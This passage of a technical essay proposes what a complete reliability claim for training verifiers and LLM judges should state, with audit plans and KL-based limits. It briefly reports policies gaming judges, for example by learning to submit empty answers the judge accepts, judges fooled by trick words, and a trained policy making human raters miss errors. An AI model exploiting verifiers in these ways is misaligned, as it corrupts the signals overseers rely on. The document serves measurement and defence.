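Even when held-out accuracy ranks two verifiers correctly, it may not predict how many mistakes either will make. On the untrained policy's answers, Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge wrongly credited about twice as many criteria as their strong one in medicine (10.3% against 4.8%) and between three and four times as many in science (19.8% against 5.5%). Over the training runs, it produced about seven times as many wrong credits. The two counts define a wrong credit slightly differently, but a developer who relied on the first would have chosen the right judge and badly underestimated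 how many more wrong credits the weak one would give during training.

Sometimes no single accuracy figure measured before training could be right for every run. Gupta and Joshi describe ten training runs that used the same judge and the same mathematics problems and differed only in the random seed. The judge had the same held-out accuracy at the start of all ten. Five of the policies collapsed, mostly by learning within about 170 steps to submit empty answers that the judge accepted, and the other five did not.

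## What a complete reliability claim states

A figure such as "90% accurate" is the result of a measurement, and readers can use it only if they know what the developer measured. A complete claim about a verifier's reliability has eight parts:

- the verifier, including its version, prompt, acceptance threshold and configuration
- the reference label, and how often it is wrong on the outputs in the test
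- the prompts
- the generator and, during training, the checkpoint (a saved version of the policy)
- any optimization of the outputs, with the signal behind it and the amount, such as n, the number of training steps or the KL divergence
- the error measure, and the outputs of which it is a share
- the number of labels, and an interval
- the conditions under which the claim expires

### The verifier and its configuration

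A complete reliability claim states the verifier's configuration as well as its name. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited four configurations of mathematics checkers by rewriting 4,990 stored answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a period at the end. Two of the configurations were settings of the same library, Math-Verify, one for reading formulas in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, and one for reading plain expressions. The LaTeX setting accepted 100% of 326 answers in scientific notation, while the plain setting accepted 0% of the same answers. For answers inside a box, the rates were 75.1% and 8.0%.

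Xin considers these undocumented design differences, not defects. But a reader who knows only that a developer used Math-Verify can't tell which answers it would accept. The two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites that should have passed, although about a quarter of those were in forms that the plain setting doesn't claim to handle. This matters more for generators that often write answers in such forms. Xin recommends reporting the checker's version, its settings for extracting answers and the software it runs on.

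A claim also has to state what happens when the verifier returns no verdict. One checker in the audit crashed or timed out on 12.7% of the rewrites and accepted all the others. If a tester counts crashes as rejections, a checker that crashes on every wrong answer appears to have a false acceptance rate of 0%. Zhu's judge similarly gave usable verdicts on only 180 of 210 science answers. With a pass mark of five of the ten required elements, its pass-or-fail decisions were right for 92.8% of those 180, but for only 79.5% of all 210 if every unusable reply counts as an error.

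The company that runs a judge model can change the model without changing its name. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore tests four successive releases of one model, MiniMax-M2, as separate judges. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for people who use judges, including questions about the judge's version, the date of access, the settings, each component of the prompt, and any plans for maintaining or retiring the judge.

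### The outputs in the test

When reference labels contain errors, agreement with them is an imperfect measure of a verifier's accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite estimates that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of ratings of steps in mathematical solutions, are wrong. If a verifier's yes-or-no verdicts match labels with that error rate 95% of the time, its true accuracy is between 75% and 85%, because it must repeat at least three quarters of the wrong labels.

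An average over prompts can hide the ones on which a judge is least reliable. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether language models follow research integrity norms when prompts pressure them in different ways. Its two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with each other on 96.3% of responses overall but on 92.4% of responses to prompts with a "covert" framing, so they disagreed about twice as often on those prompts. Their agreement with human raters was also lowest there.

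If a reliability claim doesn't name the generator, readers may apply it to a generator whose answers the judge can barely assess. In Fiedler's biology test, the judge distinguished Qwen's correct answers from its wrong ones moderately well, but its verdicts may have carried no information about whether Gemma's answers were correct.

"Tested on the policy's own outputs" is still incomplete, because it could describe ordinary samples, best-of-100 winners or outputs from a policy that has moved 10 nats from its starting point. A complete claim states how much the outputs were optimized and what signal they were optimized against. A judge's low error rate on outputs from a policy trained on an exact answer key is weak evidence of how the judge would do with a policy trained on the judge's own verdicts.

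### The percentage and its limits

Even a correct percentage can mislead if readers don't know which outputs it is a share of. Suppose that at most 1% of the outputs a verifier accepts are wrong, and that it accepts 90% of correct outputs. If half of the generator's outputs are correct, the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts) is at most 0.9%. If 95% are correct, it could be as high as 17%, because wrong outputs are so rare that even a few false acceptances are a large share of them.

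A large number of labels can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of about 800 absent elements. If those verdicts were independent, the margin of error would be about 2 points. But they concerned only 13 questions, and the judge's errors clustered by question. Zhu resampled whole questions to allow for this and got an interval from 5.5% to 15.5%, about as wide as 140 independent verdicts would give.

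Fiedler recommends stating which sources of randomness an interval covers, such as the choice of test outputs, the choice of labeled outputs and repeated runs of the judge. The intervals that Lee and colleagues propose cover the first two. Rerunning a judge with the same prompt doesn't show whether its verdicts would change if its instructions were slightly different. In an early trial, Zhu's judge gave 20 answers the same scores in two runs, which it could have done even if every score were wrong.

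A reliability claim may no longer hold once one of its conditions changes. Developers should measure the verifier again when the judge is updated, when prompts come from a new source, or when the policy has moved further than the distance stated in the claim. *No Free Checker* gives an example from robotics, where some developers add a margin to a verifier's score so that the true outcome falls within the resulting range a stated share of the time. They calculate the margin from attempts with known outcomes. Once they filter new attempts by the verifier's scores, those attempts no longer come from the same distribution as the ones used to calculate the margin, so the range is no longer guaranteed to contain the true outcome as often as stated.

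### One distribution, nearby distributions or all outputs

Reliability claims also differ in how many output distributions they cover, and each kind needs different evidence.

| What the claim covers | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One named distribution | The verifier errs on at most 5% of checkpoint 400's outputs. | A random sample of those outputs with reference labels |
| Every distribution within a stated distance | It errs on at most 8.4% of the outputs of any policy within 0.01 nats of checkpoint 400. | The same sample, a proven limit and a measurement of the distance |
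| All outputs | It never accepts a wrong answer. | A proof about how the verifier works |

A claim about all outputs implies the other two, but they don't imply it. No sample, however large, can establish such a claim, while a single accepted wrong output refutes it. Formal proof checkers can meet this standard for the formal statement they are given, but most other verifiers can't.

A claim about nearby distributions holds only if the verifier, the prompts and the standard for the labels stay the same. It must also state how distance is measured, because "within 0.01 nats" and "no output more than twice as common" allow different changes and lead to different limits.

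If testers search for wrong outputs that a verifier accepts and find none, they have evidence only about the outputs their search produced, though developers sometimes treat it as evidence about all outputs. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that researchers trained to reject a set of known trick words. A new search then found other trick words that made the same judges accept wrong answers between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

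### Three claims rewritten

"Our reward model is 92% accurate" leaves out nearly everything. With invented details, a complete version could read:

> Reward model RM-2 (June 3 version) gave the better of two outputs the higher score in 920 of 1,000 comparisons (95% interval: 90.2% to 93.5%). Each comparison used a different prompt, drawn at random from the coding questions that users asked in May, and two ordinary samples from the policy before training. Three programmers with no time limit chose the better output. A second team checked 200 of their choices and reversed 4%. Nobody had used RM-2's scores to select the outputs or train the policy. The figure doesn't apply to best-of-n winners, later checkpoints or other kinds of prompts.

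This claim is about one named distribution. If the developer plans to use RM-2 for best-of-16, a more useful test would be to take groups of 16 outputs, each with at least one correct, and count how often RM-2 gives the highest score to a wrong one.

"The judge agrees with experts 85% of the time" resembles the result that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4. Most of the details for a complete version are available:

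In 2023, GPT-4 compared answers that six models of very unequal quality had written to the first part of 80 questions. It saw each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as ties. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with 85% of 859 votes by human raters, most of them graduate students. The raters agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with 66% of 1,343 votes. Without ties, GPT-4's agreement with the raters ranged from about 70% when two models were equally good to nearly 100% when one was much better.

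This version replaces "experts" with an accurate description of the raters, but it still needs the exact GPT-4 release and prompt, and a confidence interval that accounts for repeated votes on the same 80 questions. Treating the 859 votes as independent would give a margin of error of 2.4 points, which is too small.

"The checker has no false positives" turns a result about a sample into a claim about all outputs. An example is the rule-based checker, cited by Gupta and Joshi, that made no false acceptances on 500 mathematics outputs. At least 168 of those outputs were wrong, since a judge in the same test wrongly accepted that many. That is enough to rewrite the claim:

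> On 500 outputs for MATH-500 problems, the checker accepted none of the wrong answers and rejected 52 correct ones. If the outputs are independent, its false acceptance rate on outputs of this kind is at most 1.8%, with 95% confidence. The test didn't include outputs from a policy trained on the checker's verdicts.

Xin's audit shows how a claim like the original can fail. One checker accepts any number within 0.01% of the stored answer. When tested with answers that were off by one, it rejected all 1,081 whose stored answer was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose stored answer was larger. A developer who tested it only on small numbers would have found no errors and could have reported an upper limit of 0.3% on its error rate.

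For this checker, a narrower claim about all outputs can be proved. An error of 1 is more than 0.01% of any positive whole number below 10,000, so if the program follows its rule, it must reject every answer that is off by one when the correct answer is such a number. The proof also shows where the guarantee ends, which the test on small numbers could not have shown.

### A measurement plan for a training run

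Suppose a developer trains a policy on a verifier's verdicts and wants to keep the share of accepted outputs that are wrong low throughout the run. At each checkpoint, the policy generates new outputs for randomly chosen prompts, and the developer labels 300 outputs that the verifier accepts, no more than one per prompt. If none is wrong, the developer can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of accepted outputs at that checkpoint are wrong. With three errors, the limit is about 2.6%.

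Labeling accepted outputs gives no information about false rejections, so the developer should also label a smaller sample of rejected ones.

The KL-based limit is useless over a long run, but the developer can apply it between checkpoints. If two checkpoints are 0.01 nats apart, a 5% error rate at the earlier one can rise to at most about 8.4% at the later one. The table shows how the limit grows if the developer skips audits and each interval between checkpoints adds another 0.01 nats.

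| Error rate at the last audit | After one interval | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 1% | 2.7% | 5.3% | 8.7% |
| at most 5% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 17.5% |

After about 20 intervals without an audit, the limit for a 5% error rate is close to 100%. An audit replaces this growing limit with a new measurement.

To use the table, the developer must convert between shares of accepted outputs and shares of all outputs. If at most 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, then at most 1% of all outputs are false acceptances. After one interval, at most 2.7% of all outputs are false acceptances. If the verifier now accepts 60% of outputs, at most 4.5% of accepted outputs are wrong.

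Measuring the distance requires no labels. The developer samples outputs from the later checkpoint, divides each whole output's probability under that checkpoint by its probability under the earlier one, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The average is noisy, so measuring a distance of 0.01 nats to within 0.003 takes roughly 10,000 outputs.

If training keeps moving in one direction, the KL divergence from the start grows roughly with the square of the number of intervals. A policy would then move about 10 nats in 32 intervals of 0.01 nats, rather than the 1,000 intervals that dividing 10 by 0.01 gives. Auditing once per interval would require 32 audits and 9,600 labels of accepted outputs. A run that changes direction would need more of both.

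Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so at least one of the 32 may well be wrong. To be 95% confident that all 32 hold, the developer needs about 640 clean labels per audit, or roughly 20,000 in total.

If an audit finds too many errors, the developer can return to the last good checkpoint and repair the verifier. The repaired verifier has a new error function, so the old audits no longer apply to it.

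### Two published protocols

Two surveys from 2026 recommend what to report about a verifier. Gupta and Joshi wrote theirs for language models trained with reinforcement learning, and *No Free Checker* proposes nine metrics for verifiers of robot behavior. The table compares their recommendations with the eight parts of a complete claim.

| Part | Gupta and Joshi | *No Free Checker* |
|---|---|---|
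| Verifier | version, configuration, share of outputs with a verdict | – |
| Reference label | audited labels | agreement between two annotators |
| Prompts | results by problem and category | number of trials in each condition |
| Generator and checkpoint | the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training | source of the robot's behavior; first and last checkpoints |
| Amount of optimization | – | – |
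| Error measure | false acceptances and false rejections separately | the same |
| Sample size and interval | interval | number of labels |
| Expiry | – | – |

Both protocols require measurements on the trained policy's outputs, which most published error rates don't include. Neither requires reporting how far the policy has moved or when the result stops applying. Measuring only at the start and end also doesn't show when a verifier began to fail. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy trained on a weak judge peaked well before the end of training, so two measurements would have shown a developer that the judge had got worse but not when to stop.

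*No Free Checker* also suggests scoring outputs at each checkpoint with a panel of verifiers not used in training. One of its metrics divides the rise in the panel's average score by the rise in the training verifier's. If the panel's average rises from 0.50 to 0.62 while the training verifier's rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.4, so the panel's scores support 40% of the gain. This is cheaper than expert labels, but it compares averages and doesn't give an error rate. A panel may also provide less independent information than its size suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that together they provided about as much information as two independent judges.

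Both surveys recommend searching for wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. This search is a useful addition to the checkpoint plan because 300 random outputs will probably miss a flaw that appears once in 10,000. An interval of 0.01 nats could make such a flaw up to 38 times as common. The flaw would still affect fewer than 0.4% of outputs, but the next few intervals could raise that share much further.

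Fiedler also advises that if the measurements reveal a problem, the developer should weaken the claim rather than switch to the most favorable estimate.

### Cost, drift and shared mistakes

Most parts of a complete claim take only a sentence to state, because the developer already knows the verifier's version, the prompts and the amount of training. Expert labels are more expensive, and a project may not be able to afford 9,600 of them. A smaller sample supports a weaker claim. If experts check 59 accepted outputs and find no errors, that is enough to show that at most 5% of accepted outputs are wrong. Developers can also use a cheaper reference for some of the labeling. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that estimates a rule-based checker's false rejection rate during training by sending about 10% of its rejections to a small language model, although the estimate includes the small model's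 mistakes.

A developer who can't get any new labels can still honestly report the held-out result as a claim about one named distribution, but that claim gives little assurance about the verifier's accuracy during training.

During training, an audit is out of date by the time the labels arrive, because the policy has kept learning. The distance limit exists to cover this gap. Because policies can change quickly, it helps to schedule audits by distance rather than by a fixed number of steps. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarize, replacing a faulty verifier with a trusted one every 10 steps was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required doing so every 2 steps. Once training ends, the policy stops changing, so an audit of the final checkpoint stays valid as long as the prompts and the verifier remain the same.

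The most serious objection is that the reference labels may be wrong on the same outputs as the verifier. Human raters became much worse at spotting wrong answers after Wen and colleagues trained a policy on a similar signal. In that case, finding no errors in 300 labeled outputs shows only that the raters noticed none.

The developer can allow for errors the raters miss by measuring how often they catch a wrong output that the verifier has accepted. If they catch a share c of such outputs, independently each time, the developer has to divide the limit by c. In one of Wen and colleagues' tests, raters caught 59% of wrong answers before training and 35% afterward. With those rates, 300 clean labels would give a limit of 1.7% or 2.8% instead of 1%. Using the earlier rate after training would make the verifier look better than it is, so the developer has to measure c again as the policy changes.

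To measure c, the developer needs outputs known to be wrong. One way is to insert errors into correct outputs from the current policy and mix these with the outputs that raters are labeling. Xin's audit used the same principle for short answers, where the right verdict follows from how the test was made. But inserted errors may be easier to spot than the policy's own, which would make the measured catch rate too high. Where possible, it is better to use a reference whose verdict doesn't depend on how persuasive the output is, such as running a program on a large set of tests not used in training.

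If raters never notice a certain kind of error, c is zero for that kind, and more labels from them won't help. The reliability claim then has to be about agreement with those raters, given the time and tools they had, not about correctness.
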